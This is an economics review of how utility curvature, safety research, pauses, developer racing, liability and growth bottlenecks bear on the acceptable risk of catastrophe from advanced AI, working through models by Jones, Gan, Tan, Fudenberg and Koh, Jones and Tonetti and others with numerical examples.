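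At a productivity of 0.69, the learn-first policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. Customers receive no AI services for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services. If the regulator can be sure that productivity is no lower than the central estimate, it needs only 7.5 months of learning to reach the same 8 percent risk, and customers lose only 4.1 percent of that value. Better evidence about the productivity of safety research is therefore valuable even if the research itself doesn't improve.

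The numbers in this scenario are judgments by the AI Futures Project and further assumptions by Gan, not estimates from data. The project judged that a system of outside safety assessments could lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Gan represents that system as a 12-month pause and calculates how productive safety research would have to be for the pause to achieve that reduction.

A different judgment could reverse the result. If the same pause lowered the risk only to 50 percent, his equation would give a productivity of 0.70, barely enough for the learn-first policy. If it lowered the risk to 60 percent, productivity would be 0.43, and no policy could keep both promises.

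The 75 percent figure for full-speed risk matters less than one might expect, but only because Gan tightens the ceiling along with it. If that risk were 10 percent and the ceiling stayed at 4.9 percent a month, the minimum productivity would fall from 0.57 to about 0.21.

Gan reports the risk and the loss of services separately and doesn't weigh one against the other, but the two can be compared roughly using Jones's numbers. If a remaining life is worth 120 years of consumption, lowering the chance of death by 67 percentage points is worth about 80 years of consumption. Losing 13 percent of five years of AI services would take away at most 0.65 years of consumption, even if people consumed nothing else. No plausible value of γ would make the lost services outweigh the lower risk. Preferences would matter again if the reduction in risk were much smaller or the delay much longer.

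### The value of waiting

Waiting can give people time to find out how dangerous a technology is or to make it less dangerous. According to Jones, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) shows that the best policy may be to delay adoption when the harms are irreversible. Gan notes that that paper and Gans (2025) both study adoption while society is still learning about harms.

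Jones's single gamble can illustrate why learning is valuable. Suppose AI would raise growth to 10 percent and has a 70 percent chance of being harmless. If it isn't harmless, it has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, so the overall risk is 3 percent. With γ = 2, the planner would accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent, so adopting AI immediately is better than never adopting it.

Suppose a year of testing would reveal which kind of AI this is. The planner would adopt the harmless kind and reject the dangerous one, since 10 percent is above the cutoff. With Jones's numbers, waiting a year raises welfare from 331 to 336, and the planner would be willing to wait up to 15 years for the answer.

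With log utility, the planner's cutoff is 36 percent. This planner would adopt AI even after learning that it was the dangerous kind, so the test couldn't change the decision and the planner would only lose by waiting for it. The curvature of utility therefore affects both the value of information and the willingness to take risks.

The example assumes that people can learn about AI's dangers without being exposed to them. But some harms may appear only when millions of people use a system, in which case the planner would learn little from an AI that nobody uses. If society could shut AI down as soon as harm appeared, it could learn by using AI cautiously. Waiting is more attractive when the harm is irreversible, as extinction is, because society cannot learn from it and then change course.

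Gan studies the other benefit of waiting, which is that research makes later models safer. A month of pause is worthwhile if

m · A > w

where m is the share of later danger that a month of research removes, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of operating the current model for another month. At the start of his scenario, m is 0.086, A is 1.39 and w is 0.002. The month removes 0.119 of later hazard and adds 0.002, so it is clearly worth taking. By month 16 of the 18, the current model is dangerous and little of the danger lies ahead, so a further pause at the usual rate of research would raise the total risk.

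An early pause is usually best in Gan's scenario. But if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, and half of what researchers learn early on doesn't apply to the final models, the best time to start a 12-month pause is after about nine months. The risk is then 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the start.

If safety research achieves nothing, limits on computing power that delay development by a year only add state risk, raising the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A year-long pause at the very beginning would still lower that probability by 4.7 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the laboratory then moves through the most dangerous stages faster. The pause could instead raise the probability if step hazard rises more than proportionally with speed.

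### When preferences still matter

Society can do more or less safety work even when the productivity of that work is fixed. The earlier example of a 10 percent risk shows when γ affects the remaining risk. The figures follow from Jones's condition, counting the cost of all ten years and setting the value of life so that v is 6 at today's income. Spending a given share of GDP on safety has the same effect when income triples.

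| Situation | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's income, half the risk removable | 6.4% | 6.7% | 6.9% |
| Triple income, half the risk removable | 6.2% | 5.7% | 5.4% |
| Today's income, all the risk removable | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Triple income, all the risk removable | 1.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

If half of the danger can't be removed, the remaining risk stays above 5 percent whatever γ is. With triple the income, a planner with γ = 3 spends 35 percent of GDP on safety and one with γ = 1 spends 20 percent, but the extra spending lowers the risk by less than one percentage point. Without that limit on what safety work can remove, the same difference in preferences more than halves the remaining risk.

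Whether higher curvature (γ) raises or lowers spending on safety depends on income. A planner with γ = 3 spends less than one with γ = 1 at today's income, but more once income has tripled, because v rises faster with consumption when γ is higher. We therefore can't infer from Jones's calculation for today's Americans how a society already enriched by AI would respond to danger.

Preferences matter most when society can still refuse AI. As a rough exercise, suppose Jones's gamble carried Gan's risks, with growth rising to 10 percent and lifespans unchanged. At a 75 percent risk, planners with γ of 1, 1.5, 2 and 3 would all refuse. If safety research cut the risk to 8 percent, only those with γ of 1 and 1.5 would accept. At 2 percent, the risk under Gan's learn-first policy at his central estimate of productivity, the planner with γ = 2 would also accept, and the one with γ = 3 would be close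 to indifferent.

If AI also halved death rates, all four would accept the 8 percent risk and refuse the 75 percent one. The decision would then depend on how well the safety research had worked, not on γ.

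## The view that developers' incentives set the risk, whatever the public prefers

Competing companies and governments, rather than a single social planner, decide how quickly to build AI. On this view, the risk depends on how much developers gain by being first and how much of the damage they count as their own. The curvature of the public's utility function, γ, matters only if laws, courts or shareholdings make the decision-makers take it into account. If a profitable launch has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone and nobody can stop it, the risk is 20 percent whether the public's γ is 1 or 3.

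### Racing by cutting safety

The idea goes back to a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins, and the probability of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is called enmity.

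Suppose all teams can see each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the next team can overtake it with a safety just below s − Δ. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e) to that team, so it overtakes if s is greater than Δ/e. The leader therefore goes no higher than Δ/e, and the probability of disaster is

1 − Δ/e, or zero if Δ is at least e

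With two teams, enmity e = 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average risk is 67 percent. With five teams it is 83 percent, because the leader's margin is usually smaller. Halving enmity lowers the two-team risk to 42 percent, as does doubling μ, the weight of capability relative to safety. The risk therefore depends on both technology and the teams' preferences.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms split scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom" once AGI arrives. When more firms share the same total resources, a larger part goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

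A made-up example, simpler than their model, reproduces the main results. In it, the chance of doom equals the share of its resources that the winning firm puts into speed. The winner gains 1 if it reaches AGI without doom, and every firm loses 1 if doom occurs. If the whole industry put everything into speed, AGI would take 3.3 years on average. Firms discount the future at 5 percent a year.

| Firms sharing the resources | Chance of doom | Average wait for AGI | Chance of doom if each firm's resources double |
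|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 20 years | 14% |
| 2 | 23% | 15 years | 22% |
| 3 | 25% | 13 years | 25% |
| 6 | 27% | 12 years | 28% |
| 10 | 28% | 12 years | 29% |

With three firms, each just breaks even. Each has a one-in-three chance of reaching AGI first and a 75 percent chance that all goes well if it does, so it has a 25 percent chance of winning the prize and the same chance of suffering doom. With six firms, each has a 12 percent chance of the prize and a 27 percent chance of doom. All six would be better off if AGI never came, yet none gains by dropping out. Co-author Wioletta Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it is in the market, so it "may as well participate".

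Extra resources have opposite effects on either side of the same break-even point. Below it, firms look forward to AGI and move fast partly because they are impatient. More resources bring AGI closer anyway, so firms can put a larger share into safety. Above the break-even point, AGI is bad news on average, and firms hold back because they want to postpone it. When every firm has more resources, AGI comes soon whatever any one of them does, so holding back achieves less. This is why UChicago Harris reports that restricting computing power doesn't always help, and that the better policy may combine fewer competitors with more support for each.

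In the example, the risk depends heavily on how much the firms themselves fear doom. If each of the three firms would lose ten times the value of the prize, rather than an amount equal to it, the risk they run would fall from 25 percent to 5 percent. The calculation does not include the public's losses.

### Launching at a loss

Even the developers' own fear of catastrophe drops out in a model by Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper revised in 2026. Two players can each launch AGI, and the launch costs I. With probability π the AGI is safe and worth V, of which the player who didn't launch receives a share S. Otherwise both players lose D. Their expected payoffs are

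Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss, (1 − π)D, is the same for the leader and the follower, so it cancels when a player compares the two roles. Leading is better than following once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), but the leader breaks even only at a higher value, (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). When V is between these two values, which Tan calls the "suicide region", players launch even though they expect a net loss.

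His planner adds up both players' payoffs and so counts the loss twice. The planner launches only if V is above (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π. As an invented example, let a launch cost $100 billion, the chance of safe AGI be 90 percent, and the follower get nothing:

| Loss to each player in a catastrophe | Competitors launch if AGI is worth | The leader breaks even at | The planner launches at |
|---|---|---|---|
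| $1 trillion | $0.11 trillion | $0.22 trillion | $0.33 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $0.11 trillion | $1.2 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $0.11 trillion | $11 trillion | $22 trillion |

Both players are risk-neutral, so γ does not appear in the model. It could enter through D, since people with γ of at least 1 value survival more as they get richer. But a higher D would make only the planner more cautious. The competitors would still launch when they did before, so the outcome would be further from what people want.

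A larger D can even speed up the race if each player thinks it is more careful than the other. Suppose a laboratory puts its own chance of building safe AGI at 90 percent and its rival's at 80 percent. With a loss of $10 trillion at stake, launching before the rival reduces the laboratory's expected loss by $1 trillion. It would therefore pay the $100 billion launch cost even if the AGI earned nothing.

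The cancellation depends on assuming that if a player waits, the rival launches at that very moment, with the same chance of disaster. If neither launched, neither would face the danger, and a player in the suicide region would be better off than by leading. Launching there therefore makes sense only for a player convinced that the rival is about to launch. Tan contrasts AGI with nuclear deterrence, where a larger potential loss does make a first strike less attractive. The contrast arises because waiting preserves the peace in his nuclear example but not in his AGI example. He accepts that players might cooperate before a race begins, citing a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if the loss from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. He argues that his own result applies once the race is under way.

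### When a shared danger slows rivals down

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. They find that the firms restrain themselves when the danger is great enough. Safety knowledge advances at its own fixed speed. Danger arises only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, and a catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits.

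Suppose that developing at full speed adds 10 percent a year to a firm's own profits and takes 6 percent a year from its rival's, and that safety advances at half of full speed. If both firms race, profits grow by 4 percent a year. If both keep pace with safety, profits grow by 2 percent and there is no danger. Let the hazard be constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, and let the firms start level with each other and with safety. Their formulas then give three ranges:

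- With a hazard below 2 percent a year, the firms can't sustain a safe pace. Racing gains them 2 percentage points of growth, which is more than the danger costs them.
- Between 2 and 5 percent, racing and pacing are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. Both would do better by pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race as well.
- Above 5 percent, permanent racing breaks down. The danger now outweighs the 5 percent of profit growth that a firm gives up by slowing to the safe pace, so it gains by slowing for a while even if the other firm never does.

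A less dangerous technology can therefore lead to a worse outcome. At a hazard of 1.9 percent the firms race and catastrophe is certain eventually, whereas at 5.1 percent they can keep pace with safety indefinitely, with no risk. Faster safety progress and more patient firms also favour pacing.

In the middle range, cooperation depends on how soon a firm can detect that its rival has stopped cooperating. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model. In the example, with a 5 percent discount rate, firms can sustain pacing with a delay of up to 12 years if the hazard is 3 percent a year, but only about 2 years if it is 2.2 percent.

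The disagreement with Tan is mostly about whether rivals can reciprocate a developer's restraint. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a verbal argument similar to Fudenberg and Koh's. It rejects the common view of AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. It argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race and isn't in a developer's own interest.

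Whether a developer's personal curvature matters also depends on how rivals would respond. Currie, in a student paper, adds a race to growth models like Jones's and compares the outcome with what a benevolent planner would choose. Suppose the head of a laboratory has γ = 2 and consumes ten times as much as the average American. This person's utility is already 6.9 out of a possible 7, so even unlimited wealth would justify a risk of death of only 1.4 percent. If holding back would lead rivals to hold back too, this person should hold back. If a rival will launch an equally dangerous system tomorrow, holding back saves nobody, and any gain from winning favours launching.

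### Three laboratories in numbers

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the harm from competition. He applies the takeoff scenario from his earlier papers to three competing laboratories. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys the value of all three. If they survive, each keeps a business of some value, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership. A laboratory that arrives earlier is more likely to win the prize.

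Each laboratory has to decide whether to accept another month of delay. Let V be the amount by which that month would lower the cumulative hazard. If one rule bound all the laboratories, they would accept the month when V is at least r, their monthly discount rate. A laboratory on its own accepts it only when

V ≥ N·r + k·(N − 1)·s

Here N is the number of laboratories, k measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and s is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The discount rate is multiplied by N because each laboratory bears only one Nth of the hazard that its speed adds. The last term is the profit from overtaking others. With r at 0.25 percent, k at 0.075 and s at one half, a month of delay is worthwhile under a common rule if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. A racing laboratory requires a reduction of at least 0.083, which is 33 times as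 much.

| Situation | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five laboratories racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Three, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule here maximises the laboratories' joint profit and leaves out the public's losses. A cartel of these developers would therefore choose 69 months without prompting from people with a high γ. Most of the danger in the scenario comes from conflict among the developers rather than between developers and the public.

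The result in the row with at most 12 months' delay looks worse than that of Gan's earlier learn-first policy, which also took 30 months and left a risk of 8 percent. Laboratories in the race model keep safety research at 5 percent of their computing power, while the learn-first policy raised that share a great deal.

Gan chose k so that three racing laboratories would finish in 18 months, so the model doesn't independently confirm that competition makes them go that fast. The contest's share of the extra risk is also uncertain, because it depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap between 75 and 6 percent risk. But if each laboratory first has to count all the hazard it adds, risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Laboratories race this hard only when there is a prize for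 speed and the danger falls mostly on others. Gan's laboratories also choose one research share for the whole takeoff, so they can't react to each other, which rules out the mutual restraint that Fudenberg and Koh find.

### When households lose income instead

Competition can also leave the public poorer without killing anyone, and curvature matters here in a different way. In his paper on stock prices, which is labeled as AI-generated, Chen also asks when households would want to stop AI because it might take away their income.

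In the paper's example, a leap in AI that raises total consumption by half has a 1 percent chance of arriving each year. The typical household starts with 70 percent of all consumption. If the leap arrives, there is a 70 percent chance that the household's consumption more than doubles. Otherwise, its share of the total halves, the owners of private AI capital get the rest, and the household's consumption falls by a quarter. The household can block AI development for good by giving up 1 percent of its consumption forever.

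Development is efficient here in the sense that the winners could compensate the losers, and the odds favour the household. When the curvature of utility is γ = 10, the household still blocks AI, because losing a quarter of its consumption would lower its utility 12 times as much as infinite consumption would raise it. With γ = 2, the household would let AI go ahead, because the loss is only a third as large as the gain from infinite consumption.

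Chen shows that a threshold for γ exists but doesn't compute it for this example. With growth of 2 percent, a discount factor of 0.96 and no extinction risk, the threshold is about 8.8. If blocking AI cost nothing, it would be about 5.1. Both thresholds are well above the values of 1 to 3 that Jones uses, so his more cautious planners would not object to AI on these grounds.

The household objects only because it can't insure itself. Much of the valuable AI capital is founders' stakes and companies that don't exist yet, and ordinary investors can't buy either. If they could, the household's consumption would rise by half however the leap turned out, and it would not block AI at any γ above 1.

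The paper's utility function lacks the constant ū, so extinction would count as an improvement. In a preface written without AI, Chen concedes that the proposition is incorrect as stated and holds only if extinction risk is excluded. In the model, households can also stop AI whenever they choose to pay for it, a power they lack in the race models.

Other models address whether automation could shrink the whole economy. Imas's essay *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* works through a case in which the owners of capital already have nearly everything they want. Output equals what people buy, so it is baseline spending divided by the share of extra income that goes unspent. Workers spend 90 percent of extra income and owners 20 percent. When workers receive 60 percent of all income and baseline spending is 38, output is 38/0.38, or 100. If AI cuts workers' share to 5 percent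 and cheaper goods raise baseline spending only to 40, output falls to 40/0.765, or about 52.

The economy would shrink outright only if automation were nearly total, owners stopped wanting more, and savings didn't flow back into investment, for instance because interest rates couldn't fall far enough. Bounded utility doesn't mean that owners stop wanting more, because someone with γ = 2 always prefers more consumption, however little it adds. The result also depends on how much people buy as prices fall. If cheaper goods doubled baseline spending to 76, output would stay at about 99. Imas considers shrinkage unlikely, partly because people have always found new things to want.

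He also describes *Robots Are Us*, a model by Seth Benzell and co-authors in which the harm comes from too little saving. Software lasts longer as technology improves, so old code competes with the programmers who would write new code. Wages fall, and because young workers save out of their wages, the capital stock shrinks. In a simulation with the saving parameter at 0.2, national income first rises by 7.8 percent and then drops to 4.2 percent below its starting point, while wages fall by 25 percent. With the parameter at 0.85, welfare is permanently higher. The outcome depends on how much the young save, and technology can do harm only if durable software displaces enough well-paid work.

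### How public preferences could count again

Governments could impose the common rule that competing laboratories can't reach by themselves. The public would probably favour such a rule. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a Pew poll from February 2026, found by an AI agent, in which 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. Developers may welcome the rule too, since Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms can sincerely support regulation because shared limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

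A rule would also make curvature (γ) matter again, as productive safety research would. In Gan's model, the rule leaves a 6 percent risk. At that risk, planners with γ of 1 or 1.5 would accept Jones's gamble on 10 percent growth with unchanged lifespans, and those with γ of 2 or 3 would refuse it.

The rule has to cover speed as well as safety. If all laboratories in Gan's model had to devote 25 percent of their computing power to safety, they would race harder, and the risk would fall only from 75 to 54 percent. He applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but no speed limit or penalties, so in his model it wouldn't slow the race.

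Restraint by one company is a weaker substitute. UChicago Harris reports that if a firm can convincingly commit to moving more carefully, its competitors should also slow down, and that a cautious government project could have the same effect. Gan finds that the competitors' response depends on the value of the prize. With three laboratories, if one slows down slightly, the others do the same only if the prize is worth more than three times the business each survivor keeps. If it is worth less, they speed up.

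Liability works by making the leader's loss larger than the follower's, so the two losses no longer cancel out. Tan calculates that a penalty of twice each player's loss, payable if AGI proves unsafe, would delay a launch until the planner would approve it. If each player would lose $10 trillion, the penalty is $20 trillion, which he admits nobody could pay. Courts also couldn't collect it after an extinction, so he proposes that developers deposit the money beforehand and forfeit it if they launch without a safety certificate. His formula overstates the deposit needed, because it assumes developers pay only if AGI proves unsafe, whereas they would forfeit the deposit for any uncertified launch. At a 10 percent risk, a certain forfeit would need to be only a tenth as large, or $2 trillion, which is still more than most companies could raise.

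Liability can do more to prevent lesser accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should already lead AI companies to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, because safety is hard to separate from product quality. But it finds signs that companies neglect catastrophic risks, such as reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities.

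Developers have less reason to race if they share the prize. In Tan's model, in the example with a $10 trillion loss, the follower would have to receive 48 percent of AGI's value for competitors to wait as long as the planner would. Firms could share the value through a windfall clause, a promise made in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* finds that such clauses can in theory guarantee full safety and leave firms better off if they sign before anyone has a clear lead and trust each other to honour the promise. Shareholders who owned equal stakes in every laboratory would also have an interest in a slower race, since they would gain nothing when one laboratory overtook another.

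Imas suggests giving the public a stake through a national fund that pays everyone dividends from capital and whose shares nobody can sell. Chen considers taxing AI owners after a leap and finds that even wasteful transfers would be enough to compensate households if output grew tenfold. A household whose consumption would otherwise halve ends up with 3.5 times as much as before, even though more than a quarter of the money is lost in the transfer. Either policy would protect people against losing their income, which would remove Chen's reason for blocking AI. Neither makes extinction less likely, and a public that shares in the gains may be more willing to accept that risk.

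## How far technology can raise consumption, and when that matters

Economists disagree widely about how much richer AI could make people. Jones's examples use growth of 10 percent a year or infinite consumption, and Growiec and Prettner try rates of up to 40 percent. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) simulate a future in which AI merely continues the automation of the past, and growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. For the next decade, they cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise annual productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's estimate, made in reply, of 0.7 points.

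### What makes growth explode

Today, adding machines without adding workers brings smaller and smaller gains, because somebody has to operate them. If machines could do every job, including building more machines, this limit would disappear. Output would be proportional to the stock of machines:

Y = B · K

B is the output that each unit of capital produces in a year. If society invests 20 percent of output and 5 percent of its capital wears out each year, as Jones and Tonetti assume, capital and output both grow at 0.2·B − 0.05. When B is 0.4, its value at the start of their simulations, growth is 3 percent a year. If better technology doubles B, growth rises to 11 percent, and if B doubles again, to 27 percent.

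*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the literature and finds that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even if people still did all the research. Automating research would speed up the rise in growth but might not be enough to cause it.

Research may disappoint because ideas get harder to find. In Jones and Tonetti's model, research spending has to grow by 3 percent a year to make knowledge grow by 1 percent. Whether growth explodes depends on whether the feedback from income to research and back to income is strong enough to overcome this. They illustrate the feedback with a simple equation for income X, measured relative to today's:

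growth rate of X = g · X^(Φ−1)

Φ measures the strength of the feedback. If Φ is 1, growth stays constant. If Φ is below 1, growth fades unless something else sustains it, such as a growing population. If Φ is above 1, growth rises with income, and income becomes infinite after 1/((Φ−1)·g) years, where g is the starting growth rate. Starting from 2 percent growth, this takes 50 years if Φ is 2 and 500 years if Φ is 1.1.

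### When one task becomes free

Suppose an economy needs two equally important tasks, and society completes amounts a and b of them. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of the other. When σ is one half, output is

Y = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

With a and b both at 1, output is 1. If AI makes the first task ten times as productive, output rises to 1.82, and if it makes it a hundred times as productive, output rises to 1.98. Even if the first task's productivity rises without limit, output only doubles, because the second task hasn't changed. The limit is 1.35 if σ is 0.3 and 8 if σ is 0.75. It disappears only when σ is 1 or more.

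Workers from the first task could move to the second. If they all moved and were equally good at it, b would double and output would reach 4 with σ at one half, which is still finite. An essential natural resource can limit output as the second task does, even if machines do all the work.

Jones and Tonetti call tasks that limit output in this way "weak links". If AI performs without limit a set of tasks that now accounts for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes, GDP is multiplied by

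(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP. Unlimited free software would therefore raise GDP by 2 percent if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1 percent if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also suppose that AI takes over all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. GDP then rises by just under a fifth if σ is 0.3, rises by half if σ is 0.5, and more than triples if σ is 0.75.

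These gains would be larger if displaced workers found other jobs. If the cognitive workers moved to the remaining human tasks and doubled the labour available for them, the recalculated gain with σ at 0.3 would be 48 percent.

### How strong the weak links are

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. They base this partly on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly give elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. Those figures should be upper limits for σ, because they include the effect of machines taking over new tasks.

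Their other evidence comes from computers. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to information technology fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have spent a growing share of their income on it as it became cheaper.

This is good evidence about the gains from improving machines that can do only some tasks, but little evidence about which tasks future machines will be able to do. A low σ doesn't prevent an explosion if machines eventually do every task. In an earlier model by Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, bottlenecks may restrain growth, but growth can explode if AI fully automates both production and research.

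Suppose 5 percent of tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti suggest tasks such as running a kindergarten class and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. With σ at 0.3, unlimited automation of everything else raises output about 3.6-fold. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year.

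They simulate two speeds of automation. In the slower simulation, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, the gap they estimate for American business since 1950. By 2060, income is only 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth. In the faster simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

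Some observers consider even the faster simulation too slow. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because AI will automate work earlier than Jones is willing to consider. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the disagreement between economists and AI researchers largely to how seriously economists take weak links.

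Jones and Tonetti's estimates of past automation are shaky. They asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how automated each task was in each period. If automation went half as fast as these estimates imply, the improvement gap for American business would fall from at least 3.6 points to at least 0.1.

The slower simulation is also close to the threshold for an eventual explosion, which is a Φ above 1. Its Φ is 0.95, assuming that capital's share of income settles at about 36 percent. With the other inputs unchanged, a share of 38 percent would raise Φ above 1, and Jones and Tonetti's figure for 2023 is 42 percent. But even at that share, Φ would be only about 1.16, and by the simple equation the explosion would be some 300 years away.

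### Looking for the start of an explosion

The economist William Nordhaus proposed checking whether American data already show the changes that should precede an economic singularity. In 2021 he concluded that the singularity was "not near". *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that productivity and wage growth was slowing rather than speeding up, and that the capital stock was shrinking relative to output. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were both rising, but at those rates each would take a century or more to become dominant.

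Commenters there compared his tests with David Roodman's projection of more explosive growth, which came from fitting a curve to the long-run trend. One reply was that population growth may have driven the past acceleration and won't continue. AI could speed up growth in the same way if machines can do the work of additional people, so the long-run trend doesn't settle the question either.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates three of Nordhaus's tests every month and adds nine indicators. In July 2026 it reported "no decisive evidence of transformation":

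| Evidence for a transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; electricity generation; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software relative to research assets |
| Neutral | Growth of output, of energy use and of two measures of productivity; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

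Both "strong" indicators have been rising since long before recent AI. The lab compares today's values with a range centred on the 2010 trend level, so an indicator can count as strong evidence without rising any faster than before.

One test the lab dropped was whether capital grows faster than output. Nordhaus treated this as a sign of a singularity, but capital could instead grow more slowly than output as growth speeds up. In the example where machines do every job, capital falls from 2.5 times annual output to 1.25 times as growth rises from 3 to 11 percent.

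In Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation, growth is 4.2 percent from the start, in 2020. The lab finds that output growth is still around its historical average, so the economy isn't on that path so far, although growth could still take off later. Growth over the next decade should show whether the simulation is right.

We will learn much less from GDP about whether growth has a ceiling. In the slower simulation, income follows almost the same path for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or 3 percent of tasks always need people. Interest rates might be an earlier sign, since people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and rates rise when people save less. Rates are somewhat high now, but this can happen for many other reasons.

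The most direct sign of full automation may be in electronics. The lab estimates what share of each dollar spent on electronics pays for capital rather than labour, counting the whole supply chain. If that share reached 100 percent, machines could make more machines without any workers. It is currently flat or falling slightly, so a long, steady rise would be notable.

Cheaper computing tends to lower computing's share of income when σ is below 1, while new uses raise it. If the share rose strongly while computing kept getting cheaper, AI would probably be removing weak links faster than before.

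### What a limit on growth does to the acceptable risk

The cutoff formula from Jones's single gamble shows how much these disagreements matter for a planner deciding whether to use AI. The rows for 10 percent growth and an immediate economic singularity repeat the earlier cutoffs for comparison. The other rows are additional calculations that use the same formula or extend it to delayed and one-off gains. In every row, lifespans don't change and growth without AI is 2 percent.

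| What AI brings if people survive | γ = 1.01 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% growth | 3.4% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 4% growth | 12% | 4.8% | 2.5% |
| 10% growth | 35% | 10% | 4.9% |
| 30% growth | 63% | 14% | 6.3% |
| Immediate economic singularity | 93% | 17% | 7.1% |
| Economic singularity after 34 years | 88% | 6.7% | 1.9% |
| One-off 3.6-fold rise, then 2% growth | 15% | 8.7% | 5.3% |

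How much AI can raise growth matters a lot when γ is close to 1. Limiting AI to 4 percent growth instead of a singularity then lowers the acceptable risk by 81 percentage points. When γ = 2, utility has a ceiling, and the same limit lowers the acceptable risk by less than 5 points, from 7.1 to 2.5 percent. The limit would still change the planner's decision if the actual risk lay between those two figures.

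By contrast, the timing of the gains matters more to a planner with γ = 2 than to one with γ near 1. Suppose people take the risk now, but growth stays at 2 percent until a singularity in 34 years, roughly when growth explodes in Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation. The delay hardly matters to a planner with γ near 1, because infinite consumption is worth waiting for. A planner with γ = 2 lowers the cutoff from 7.1 to 1.9 percent, because ordinary growth would have nearly doubled consumption by then anyway.

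For the same reason, permanent weak links needn't make AI much less attractive to a planner with γ = 2. If 5 percent of tasks always need people, income can rise at most 3.6-fold. For this planner, an immediate rise of that size justifies slightly more risk than 10 percent growth forever. If growth then slowed to 0.5 percent a year, the cutoff would still be 4.1 percent. With γ at 1.01, the cutoff would be 7 percent, far below the 93 percent for a singularity.

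### Whether the same limits make AI safer

These comparisons vary the benefits of AI but hold the danger fixed, though the same technical limits could affect both. Jones notes in *The A.I. Dilemma* that AI seems most likely to threaten human existence in the cases where it could raise living standards most. An AI that still needs people to run power stations and repair machines can't replace the whole workforce, and it would have trouble operating without them.

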